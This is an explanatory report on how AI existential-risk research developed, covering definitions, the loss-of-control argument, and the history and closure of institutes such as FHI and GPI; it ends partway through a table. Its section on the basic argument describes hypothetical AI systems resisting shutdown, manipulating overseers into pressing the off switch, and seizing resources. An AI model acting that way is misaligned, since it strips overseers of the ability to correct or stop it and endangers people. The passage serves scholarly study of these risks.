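# How existential risk from AI entered philosophy, law and journalism

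## What is existential risk from AI, and what counts as taking it up?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Novelists and a few pioneers of computing raised the idea first. In the 1990s and 2000s small groups, mostly outside universities, began to work on it steadily, and philosophers, lawyers, journalists and governments have since taken it up. They disagree about how likely such an outcome is, and some doubt that the question deserves the attention it gets.

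### Existential, extinction and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the term its usual definition: a risk that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom arrived at this definition by sorting risks by scope and intensity. Scope is how many people are threatened, from one person (personal) to all of humankind (global). Intensity is how badly they are harmed. People can recover from an endurable harm, or at least cope with it, while a terminal one kills them or cripples their lives for good. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal.

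Bostrom treats the probability of an existential risk as subjective. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because the people who had to decide didn't know enough to rule it out.

Extinction risk covers only the end of the human species, whereas existential risk also includes futures where people survive but civilisation either never recovers or settles permanently into some terrible state. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, found wide agreement that extinction counts as an existential risk, but much less agreement about what else does. Some scholars include a worldwide collapse of civilisation, and others include suffering on an astronomical scale. Humanity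 will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, says the catastrophe is dying out too early.

Anyone who uses the broad definition needs some view of what humanity's potential is. Bostrom's 2002 paper counts it as an existential disaster if human life continues but people never develop into "posthumanity". Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace this to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Someone who finds that ideal unattractive may still worry a great deal about extinction. Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, suggest distinguishing the two terms.

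A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very severe global harm, which humanity might survive and recover from. The term has no agreed threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, gives two that are in use. One is ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, and the other is the death of a tenth of the world's population.

A nuclear war between India and Pakistan illustrates the difference between the concepts. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one modelling team's estimate that more than two billion people could die as smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. A rival team expects less soot and a milder outcome. Two billion deaths would be roughly a quarter of humanity, far beyond either threshold, but billions of people would survive and could rebuild. Bostrom had used the same war in 2002 as an example of a risk that is not existential.

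### The basic argument

AI could contribute to a catastrophe in several ways. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes armed forces using it to fight more destructive wars or blundering into escalation, and researchers using it to advance dangerous sciences faster than anyone can govern them. Older technologies pose similar dangers. Vold and Harris write mostly about a third possibility, loss of control, because they regard it as new with AI. It is also the scenario that writers connect most directly with extinction.

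1. People may build AI systems that are far more capable than they are.
2. The goals of such a system may differ from human goals.
3. People may then be unable to correct the system or stop it.
4. A system of this kind could cause human extinction, or take humanity's future permanently out of human hands.

Earlier versions of the argument reached step 1 through an "intelligence explosion". In this process, an AI system good enough at designing AI produces a better designer, which produces a still better one, until the result is a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive abilities. Vold and Harris note that more recent writers treat this as only one possible route. The argument requires a large gap in capability between AI and humans, but not an intelligence explosion.

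Step 2 rests on what Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system's intelligence and its goals are logically independent, so great ability could go with almost any aim, including a trivial one. Nobody can therefore count on a very capable system to arrive at humane goals through intelligence alone. Someone has to give it those goals, and making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend is called alignment. In Bostrom's 2002 example of failure, the makers of a superintelligence ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The example involves no machine hating people or becoming conscious, and Vold and Harris complain that films have misled people on both points.

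The usual support for step 3 is the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. One such goal is acquiring resources. Another is staying switched on, since a system that is shut down will not finish its task. A capable system might therefore resist interference without anyone having designed it to.

Adding an off switch to an AI system may not be enough, because it is hard to make the system content to let people use it. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, in their chapter of the book by Beard and colleagues, describe an attempt by Soares and colleagues to work out what value the system should place on being shut down. If the value is too low, the system has a reason to prevent the shutdown, and if it is too high, the system has a reason to misbehave until its overseers press the button. Making the system indifferent to shutdown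 does not help much either, because it then has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the outcome is not very good.

Vold and Harris spell the argument out more fully, with four premises, and conclude only that it is possible to build AI systems that pose an existential threat. Their conclusion does not imply how likely such a threat is or when it might arise. They also remark that hardly anyone had written the argument down premise by premise before, even though Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had each defended it at book length. Philosophers dispute several steps in the argument.

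### Early warnings, and who first worked on them

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler, writing as Cellarius, sent what may be the first such warning, *Darwin Among the Machines*, to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life that develops much faster than animals do, and expects people to become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". It is hard to tell how serious the letter is, since he looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines" and ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. He thinks the machines would probably treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed and repair them, so he does not foresee extinction. But permanent domestication would arguably still be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, because the species would survive with most of its potential gone.

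Alan Turing (1951) presented *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on a BBC radio discussion programme from Manchester, and told listeners to expect that machines would eventually "take control". The mathematician I. J. Good (1965) introduced the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines. It would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good said little about how to meet that condition, and most later work on alignment is about whether anyone can.

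Despite these warnings, academics wrote little on the subject for many years, Vold and Harris observe, while Hollywood made film after film about machines taking over. Sustained discussion began elsewhere. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge published an essay on the "singularity", a point at which machine-driven progress outruns human understanding, and listed human extinction among its possible results. Transhumanists discussed such questions on the Extropians mailing list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) names Max More, Natasha Vita-More, Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky among the list's most influential members in the late 1990s and early 2000s. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded a small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

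Most of these people were enthusiasts. The Singularity Institute at first meant to build a safe advanced AI itself, for the enormous good it might do, and only later turned to the dangers. Beard and Torres think the enthusiasm led to the worry, because people who thought seriously and at length about the promise of such technologies began to see what could go wrong. Bostrom moved in transhumanist circles as well as academic ones, and in the 2002 paper he expressed surprise at how little systematic work existed. Such work was generally done outside universities, and the Future of Humanity Institute, which he founded at Oxford in 2005, was an early exception.

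Belief in a coming singularity could look eccentric even to outsiders who took threats to human survival seriously. The cosmologist Martin Rees published a book about such threats in 2003 and put the odds of civilisation lasting the century at about even. Yet he placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe", and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture.

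Two newer ideas, effective altruism and longtermism, brought the subject more people and much more money. *Effective Altruism* (MacAskill and Pummer 2020) defines effective altruism as the project of using evidence and reason to find out how to do the most good, and of acting on the answer. The movement began in 2011, and by 2020 it had thousands of members and influence over billions of dollars. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025) describes longtermism as the view that improving the long-run future is "a key moral priority of our time".

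A calculation shows why the two ideas lead some people to focus on existential risk. MacAskill and Pummer suppose that the Earth could host about 10<sup>16</sup> people over the next billion years. If so, an action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten trillion saves, in expectation, 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−13</sup> = 1,000 future lives. By this reasoning, it is as good as an action that is nearly certain to save a thousand people today. MacAskill and Pummer present this as an *objection* to effective altruism, since many people find the conclusion absurd, and they answer that effective altruists disagree about whether to reason in this way. People can also worry about extinction without accepting longtermism, because extinction would kill everyone now alive.

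### What "uptake" can mean

To ask whether a subject like this has "caught on" is to ask at least three questions, and the answers can come apart.

Attention is how much people write and say about the subject, in journal articles, news stories or films. It is the easiest to count, but a count of articles includes those that attack the idea.

Acceptance here means how many people think the risk is real and important, which can only be learned by asking them. People often answer with a "P(doom)", shorthand for their estimate of the probability that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. Vold and Harris point out that such estimates can't be checked against a record because the event has no precedent, so a survey of them measures little besides belief. Beliefs vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh found that a fast-growing number of research leaders thought human-level AI was feasible within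 decades or even years, while many still considered an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction highly unlikely.

Institutional footing means the paid posts, journals, courses, budgets, and passages in laws and treaties that keep a subject going when interest fades. A few committed donors can give a field this footing while most scholars remain unpersuaded, and the field can lose it without anyone changing their mind.

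Longtermism is itself an example of a view that has received attention without general acceptance. *Essays on Longtermism* runs to 608 pages, with contributors from philosophy, economics, psychology, law, political science and mathematics. The view had no name until recently, and publication by Oxford University Press also gives it some standing. But the editors first ask their contributors whether to accept any version of longtermism at all. The contributors include critics as well as supporters, and all their chapters add to the count of publications on longtermism.

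Judging whether a person has taken up the subject requires the same care. In 2023, twenty years after the remark about the Rapture, Rees co-edited *The Era of Global Risk*, which has one chapter on the history of work on AI as an existential danger and another on military AI. This is weak evidence that Rees's view had changed, because Rees's preface dwells on climate change, pandemics and cyberattacks, and mentions AI only in passing.

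## How did research institutes on the subject arise, and what became of them?

In 2012 Rees co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, one of the eight bodies in the table below. Four of them began inside universities, and the other four began as independent nonprofits in the United States.

| Body | Founded | Founders | Host | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
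| Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence | 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins | None (nonprofit) | Became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013; active in 2025 |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 2005 | Nick Bostrom | University of Oxford | Closed on 16 April 2024 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 2011 | Seth Baum and Tony Barrett | None (nonprofit) | Active in 2025 |
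| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | 2012 | Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn | University of Cambridge | Part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity since November 2023 |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others | None (nonprofit) | Active in 2025 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 2016 | Huw Price, Stephen Cave and others | University of Cambridge | Part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity since November 2023 |
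| Global Priorities Institute (GPI) | 2018 | Hilary Greaves (founding director) | University of Oxford | Closed at the end of July 2025 |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang | None (nonprofit) | Active in 2025 |

The nonprofits relied on donations from the start. The internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins paid for the Singularity Institute's first years. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, mostly to distribute as research grants. The Center for AI Safety received more than $5 million in its first year from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grant-making organisation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna.

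An independent nonprofit can hire whomever it likes as long as its donors keep funding it. A university institute has a respected name and many colleagues and students nearby, but the university employs its staff and holds its money. FHI was the first of the four university institutes, and its end is by far the best documented.

### A three-year project at Oxford

FHI owed its existence largely to one donor, James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. Bostrom, a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy, heard of Martin's plans through another young philosopher, Julian Savulescu, and went to the university's development office to argue for his own topics. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, repeats a legend that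 Bostrom sat next to Martin at a dinner for big donors and won him over, though the details are now hazy. A small part of the gift paid for a few researchers for three years.

FHI probably had few other possible funders. Anders Sandberg writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and that FHI began with none of these. Sandberg was one of Bostrom's first three hires and stayed until the end. He warns that his account, the institute's final report, is neither unbiased nor complete.

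Bostrom wanted to protect his researchers from the routine demands of academic life. They did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in the usual places. In return they put up with an ugly office building and contracts of two or three years. Sandberg defends the short contracts by saying that the university made it practically impossible to fire anyone, so they let FHI take a chance on unusual people without having to keep those who were a poor fit. He estimates that only about 30% of the people FHI hired were offered an extension. The arrangement probably put off people with families or secure jobs elsewhere.

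In its early years, FHI worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement rather than AI, partly with European Union money. Its staff sometimes took on less relevant research to pay the bills. The reinsurance company Amlin, for example, paid them to study whether insurers were creating a shared danger by relying on the same few models of catastrophe risk. Sandberg thinks this work was useful but not a natural fit.

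Members of FHI had talked about the dangers of AI for years before the subject became central to their research. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). In January 2011 FHI held its first conference devoted to AI, where Demis Hassabis spoke for DeepMind, then a new company. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong that year and Daniel Dewey the next to work on technical AI safety.

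*Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and much larger sums followed. Sandberg lists the main ones:

| Source of FHI's money | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, from Martin's gift | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £0.76 million |
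| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

The European Research Council added a €2 million grant for work on decisions under deep uncertainty. The 2018 grant was by far the largest, at about three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private individuals had together given in FHI's first decade. Sandberg believes that the donation behind it was then the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. Open Philanthropy had given FHI more than $20 million by July 2022, according to *Future of Humanity Institute*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

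FHI could now grow, and in 2017 Allan Dafoe arrived to start an AI governance programme, which became its largest team. In 2018 FHI launched a two-year scheme for young researchers and began funding doctoral students from almost every part of the university. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, besides interns, summer fellows and visitors. Ough writes that it had outgrown its host faculty in size, funding and public attention, and that most of its researchers were not philosophers.

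### The freeze and the closure

A faculty that mainly teaches philosophy had to process all of these appointments and grants. FHI's administrators joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. According to Sandberg, getting one small grant into FHI's account took that many emails, even after both the funder and the university had approved it. FHI found it almost impossible to hire senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty.

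Some of the delays may have mattered outside Oxford. Jan Kulveit led a project at FHI that forecast the spread of COVID-19 during the first wave, and wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but Ough reports that the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers, and the extension never happened.

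In 2020 the Faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. It made occasional exceptions after negotiation, but the freeze lasted until FHI closed. FHI was not short of money when the freeze began. A large part of the £13.3 million was never spent, because the Faculty had little capacity to process new appointments even before it blocked them.

Outside Oxford, people in power were paying more attention to FHI's ideas than ever. In 2021 FHI researchers helped write a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, which a minister praised. That year Boris Johnson, then prime minister, also quoted the FHI philosopher Toby Ord in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. By then FHI could no longer freely replace researchers who left.

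Many staff left the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Allan Dafoe's team left Oxford University in 2021 to become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. In August 2021 the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up FHI's scheme for young researchers, resigned. By June 2022 FHI had no more staff than in 2017. Tanya Singh, who held several of the senior operations posts and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left that month, and the Faculty of Philosophy lent FHI a part-time administrator to cover a fraction of her hours.

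Two scandals followed. The cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried had promised enormous sums to longtermist causes, and some FHI staff had spent part of the summer of 2022 with him in the Bahamas. His company collapsed that autumn, revealing that he had defrauded its customers. In January 2023, Bostrom published an email he had written in 1996, having learned that a critic was about to release it. In it he had used a racial slur and said that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He apologised and repudiated the email, but some of his own staff disliked the apology.

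The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated and barred him from contacting his colleagues. Ough was told that it also refused to discuss FHI's future with the remaining staff, saying this was a matter for the director. In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere, and he went back to work.

Senior staff at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) tried to save it. They considered handing its management to a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving the university altogether. None of these plans went ahead, partly because the staff did not want to give up the connection with Oxford. Late in 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university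 IT worker who had come about his computer. FHI closed on 16 April.

### Why did Oxford close it?

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty. Sandberg describes "gradual suffocation", and every former member of staff whom Ough interviewed believed the Faculty had imposed the freeze and similar measures to stifle FHI's work. Some say the worst of it began in 2018, when Chris Timpson became chair of the Faculty. Timpson declined to comment.

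FHI's former staff also describe a disagreement with the Faculty about what counts as good academic work. Niel Bowerman, an assistant director in the mid-2010s, told Ough that the Faculty valued papers in prestigious journals that other academics would cite, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom complained of a culture in which a faculty hires someone to teach ancient philosophy for forty years, then hires a replacement to do the same. He wanted to hire quickly and change topics whenever a more important one came up. An academic from another department had the impression that Oxford's philosophers had a low opinion of FHI.

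The critics, most of whom had worked at FHI, put more of the blame on its management. One of them, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who wrote the 2025 review of extinction risk, ran FHI's administration before becoming CSER's first executive director. He wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough's examples are small. Staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, travelled without filling in risk assessments, and once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, so the Faculty went on paying the monthly bill. Such lapses would not close an institute, but they can use up much of the faculty goodwill it depends on.

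More serious complaints concerned Bostrom as director. In his resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that he delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone passed the letter on to the Faculty, and Bostrom reckoned that this set FHI back about a year. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough 2025), a later and longer account, adds the view of Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI. She thinks that Bostrom's stubbornness suited a philosopher but not the head of an institute in a political environment, and that he overrode signs of trouble. She also considers much of FHI's research poor.

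Sandberg concedes much of this. He writes that FHI put too little effort into university politics and several times badly misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages. He also thinks it kept the informal habits of a small group for too long as it grew. A commenter on the LessWrong forum thread *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* gave a similar explanation, likening Oxford to a coral reef with many crannies where odd fish can live, and FHI to a fish that grew too big for its hole.

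Oxford has said very little about the closure. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that "we regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research", and that the university had decided to close FHI after such a review. The spokesperson also praised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field" and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Ough sent the university detailed questions and received the same statement. Bostrom says the university told him privately that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI, and denied that the old email had anything to do with the closure, an account Oxford has not contradicted.

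Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who worked at FHI, and the Faculty has never given its side. The admissions of fault are more credible than the accusations of malice, because Sandberg and Cotton-Barratt had good reason to think well of FHI. The two explanations are also compatible. A slow-moving faculty could well have found an institute of 40 people hard to run, and because FHI had neglected its relations with the Faculty, it had few supporters there when it needed them.

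Nothing in Oxford's statements suggests that it closed FHI because it thought existential risk was a bad subject. Ough notes that within four months the university announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty, with entirely new staff, for "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing.

### The Global Priorities Institute

GPI, which was younger than FHI and did more conventional academic work, also belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy. It closed at the end of July 2025. It had looked like evidence that the Faculty could accommodate this sort of research. Ough twice pointed out that it had survived the same bureaucracy as FHI, the second time in a book published in 2025.

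The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) began with much more money than FHI. The EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* gives its starting funds in January 2018 as £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors. GPI's researchers asked how people can do the most good, a wider subject than existential risk, and worked on topics including the long-term future, AI, animal welfare and charitable giving. They also wanted academics elsewhere to take up these questions. Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto, wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that GPI had built up a community of interested philosophers and economists under its founding director, the philosopher Hilary Greaves.

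GPI later added psychology. It tried to take part in ordinary academic life, which FHI had tried to shield its people from. GPI held 20 academic workshops and ran a programme that prepared young economists for doctoral study.

In its closing notice, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) gave the date, described its work and said it expected others to continue it, but did not explain why it was closing. Vivalt had already resigned for personal reasons, and Adam Bales was to take over as acting director. Money may have been a factor, since GPI relied on donors, though Open Philanthropy had recommended another £2,395,000 for its running costs some time after February 2023. The notice contains no complaint about Oxford, so the closure should not be read as a repeat of the dispute between FHI and the Faculty.

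GPI behaved much more like a normal academic department than FHI did, but it closed after seven years, while FHI lasted almost nineteen. This makes FHI's story harder to interpret, because the two cases together don't suggest that institutes survive by behaving like normal departments.

### Cambridge

CSER started seven years after FHI as a kind of sister institute. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, put up seed money, and ÓhÉigeartaigh brought experience from FHI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence followed in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. Existential risk from AI is only part of what either institute studies, since CSER covers all the main threats to human survival and the Leverhulme Centre covers the nature, ethics and effects of AI in general.

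In November 2023 Cambridge brought together the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the newer Centre for Human-Inspired AI in an Institute for Technology and Humanity. CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023) reports that the institute's director, Stephen Cave, and Martin Rees both spoke at the launch of technology's benefits as well as its dangers. Cambridge's vice-chancellor publicly endorsed the venture. In the same week the British government announced £10 million for research on extreme risks, although it was cutting public spending elsewhere. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed a few months later.

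CSER now also teaches, which FHI's staff did not have to do. It offers a master's degree, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience. The University of Cambridge advertised for an assistant professor to help run the degree, with applications due in February 2026. The duties included designing modules, supervising and examining students, and helping with admissions and administration. The university hopes the degree will set standards for research in the field and give new researchers and practitioners a recognised qualification.

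A degree makes an institute harder to close, because it brings in fees and the university has obligations to students partway through a course. It also gives CSER a place in the ordinary life of the university, which Sandberg thought FHI had done too little to secure. But marking and admissions take time away from research, which Bostrom designed FHI to avoid.

CSER still depends on outside money for important posts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023), a notice of a $1 million grant, CSER could not have recruited its director, the historian Matthew Connelly, without the grant, which funded the post for five years. The university initially had funds for the new assistant professor for only three years. In July 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity still listed CSER and the Leverhulme Centre among its three centres. Both are more secure than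 Oxford's institutes were, though the posts are not permanent.

### Where the work went

FHI's researchers had scattered well before the closure, and many went to independent nonprofits. The Centre for the Governance of AI is the clearest case. Sandberg writes that it left the university to escape the Faculty's restrictions, and it has done well since. An earlier FHI project by Katja Grace, Owain Evans and others grew into AI Impacts, which collects experts' views on the future of AI.

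Others left when FHI closed. Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm. According to Ough, by 2025 Ord was working at Forethought with the FHI alumnus Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. Forethought is a nonprofit in Oxford, with no tie to the university, that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Bostrom told Ough that he had had enough of academia.

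Other researchers joined AI companies. Jan Leike worked at FHI before helping to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later led alignment work at OpenAI and then moved to its competitor Anthropic. Ough counts dozens of FHI alumni at leading AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. A company can give such researchers access to its most advanced models, which no philosophy faculty can offer. But the company also makes the technology whose dangers they study, and it decides what they may publish.

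Governments were the last to set up institutes, and they had more money. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It grew out of a taskforce to which ministers had given £100 million, more than seven times FHI's largest grant. By 2025 it had over a hundred technical staff. They test advanced AI models, often before release, for abilities such as helping people to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. They also study how people might lose control of AI systems, so a government department now covers part of the older institutes' subject.

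The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same month, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was much smaller, with a first budget of up to $10 million, and it relied on voluntary agreements with AI companies for access to their models.

Both institutes have since changed their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when ministers wanted it to focus more on crime and national security. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, with instructions to work on voluntary standards, test for risks to national security and assess foreign AI systems. Neither government had passed a law to create its institute, so ministers and officials could change its name and priorities by announcement.

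## What do the research centres publish and collect?

When the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed in 2025, it left a list of its publications online. The list includes work by its staff and affiliates, along with papers that outside scholars contributed to its working paper series. Four of the list's headings concern AI:

| Heading on GPI's list | Entries | Journal articles | Working papers | Other, or no venue given |
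|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks from AI (philosophy) | 13 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Digital minds (philosophy) | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Risks and opportunities from AI (economics) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| AI and digital minds (psychology) | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 9 | 11 |

The journal column includes articles accepted but not yet printed. One paper appears under two headings, so there are 34 distinct works, and fewer than half are in journals.

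The philosophy papers on danger from AI are a small part of GPI's output. The work on digital minds is mostly about whether AI systems could be conscious and how people should treat them. The heading for risks from AI has 13 papers, compared with 40 under a single heading for longtermism, existential risk in general and population ethics. The oldest of the 13 dates from 2023, five years after GPI opened.

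### Kinds of publication

Journal articles are the usual way to reach other academics, and referees have to approve them before publication. Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem*, which GPI lists as a 2024 article in *Philosophical Studies*, presents a problem from AI safety to decision theorists.

Researchers release working papers before a journal has accepted them. In the GPI working paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), David Thorstad argues that mathematical results meant to show that AI agents will tend to seek power face five challenges. Publication by GPI therefore doesn't mean that a paper's author accepts the case for AI risk.

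Technical reports usually supply estimates for other researchers to use. Toby Newberry's *How Many Lives Does the Future Hold?* (2021) is an example from GPI. A research agenda sets out questions that a centre wants others to work on. GPI wrote agendas for philosophy, economics and psychology, and kept them online after it closed because much of the work was unfinished.

Expert surveys collect informed guesses about things nobody can yet measure. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel published an early one, *How long until human-level AI?*, in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 2011. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, instead covers projects to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains.

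Edited volumes collect scattered work. *The Era of Global Risk* (2023) introduces the field to newcomers, and *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) presents a debate among specialists. Two of the 30 main chapters in *Essays on Longtermism* are about AI. One, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, began as a much longer report that he released himself. He offers the chapter on his podcast as *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*.

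Research centres also teach this material. CSER's master's degree is the most formal example, and GPI ran a summer fellowship that introduced early-career researchers to the questions it studied.

### Bibliographies and databases

Relevant research appears in so many disciplines that nobody can read all of it, so the centres also collect and sort what other people write. CSER runs a public bibliography, The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), created by Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues. Their *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning* (2024, first published in 2020) describes how TERRA divides the work between volunteers and a machine-learning model.

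Each month TERRA's software searches Scopus, a commercial database of academic publications, for phrases such as "human extinction", "doomsday" and "existential threat". Volunteers read the titles and abstracts and mark each publication as relevant or irrelevant. A neural network trained on their decisions predicts which new publications are relevant. At least one person has to check a publication before it enters the main bibliography.

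By August 2018, 51 people had assessed 10,001 publications, of which 2,313 had been marked relevant by at least one of them. Among publications that at least two people had assessed and at least one had marked relevant, agreement averaged only 56%, or about one "no" for every "yes". The assessors agreed much more often on which publications were irrelevant.

The volunteers agreed significantly more than average on publications about AI. They seem to have regarded AI as one of the topics that most clearly belong to the field, and were less sure about war or the collapse of ecosystems. Shackelford and colleagues warn that their volunteers were not a random sample of researchers.

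The machine can save a lot of reading, but it makes many mistakes. In a test on its most inclusive setting, it found 96% of the relevant publications, but only 24% of the publications it picked were relevant. A later test, reported in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Machine Learning*, gave slightly worse figures of 95% and 21%. The centre's *All publications* includes one of the machine's mistakes, a research agenda for hospice and palliative care nurses.

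Under the inclusion rules of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a publication must be explicitly about a catastrophe on the scale of an existential risk, but it need not use that term. TERRA draws on Scopus, which covers mainly journal articles, so it misses many books, including the one Martin Rees published in 2003. In *Recent publications July 2020* (2020), an issue of its monthly digest, the centre warns that it does not endorse the papers it lists.

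PhilPapers, a broader tool for philosophers, is an online index that sorts work in philosophy into topic categories. A reader can browse a category or look up which later works cite a book such as *Superintelligence*. But the sorting is incomplete, and a plain keyword search brings up work on other subjects. PhilArchive's *Results for 'existential risk studies'*, from the index's open archive, includes a paper with no category. It also includes an article on the "emotional risk" that AI poses to people at work, which the author counts as a kind of existential risk.

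Reading lists depend on one person's or one group's judgement, but they can include anything. In 2022 AI Impacts, which grew out of an FHI project, compiled the *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI*. It includes academic books, technical papers, blog posts, forum conversations and an article from the news site Vox. An older list, *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, starts with Samuel Butler's letter of 1863. The compiler posted the list on a forum and asked readers what was missing.

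### Measuring the literature

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic count of the whole field in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, for documents containing "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". The search covered titles and abstracts, and the full text where OpenAlex had it. It returned 3,437 documents, many of them irrelevant because people also use "existential risk" for threats to a single patient or an industry.

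To sort the documents, the team used bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same sources. Rarely cited sources count for more than famous ones, because nearly everyone in the field cites a few famous works, while two papers that cite the same obscure article are probably about the same thing. If two papers share two references, one cited by 200 documents in the collection and the other by only four, the first reference adds 1/200 to the strength of the link between the papers and the second adds 1/4.

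Software then grouped the documents that had strong links to one another. The team discarded those with weak links or none, along with very small groups. After that they read titles and abstracts, and dropped any group that most of them considered irrelevant. They ended up with 1,105 documents in ten clusters:

| Cluster | Main subjects |
|---|---|
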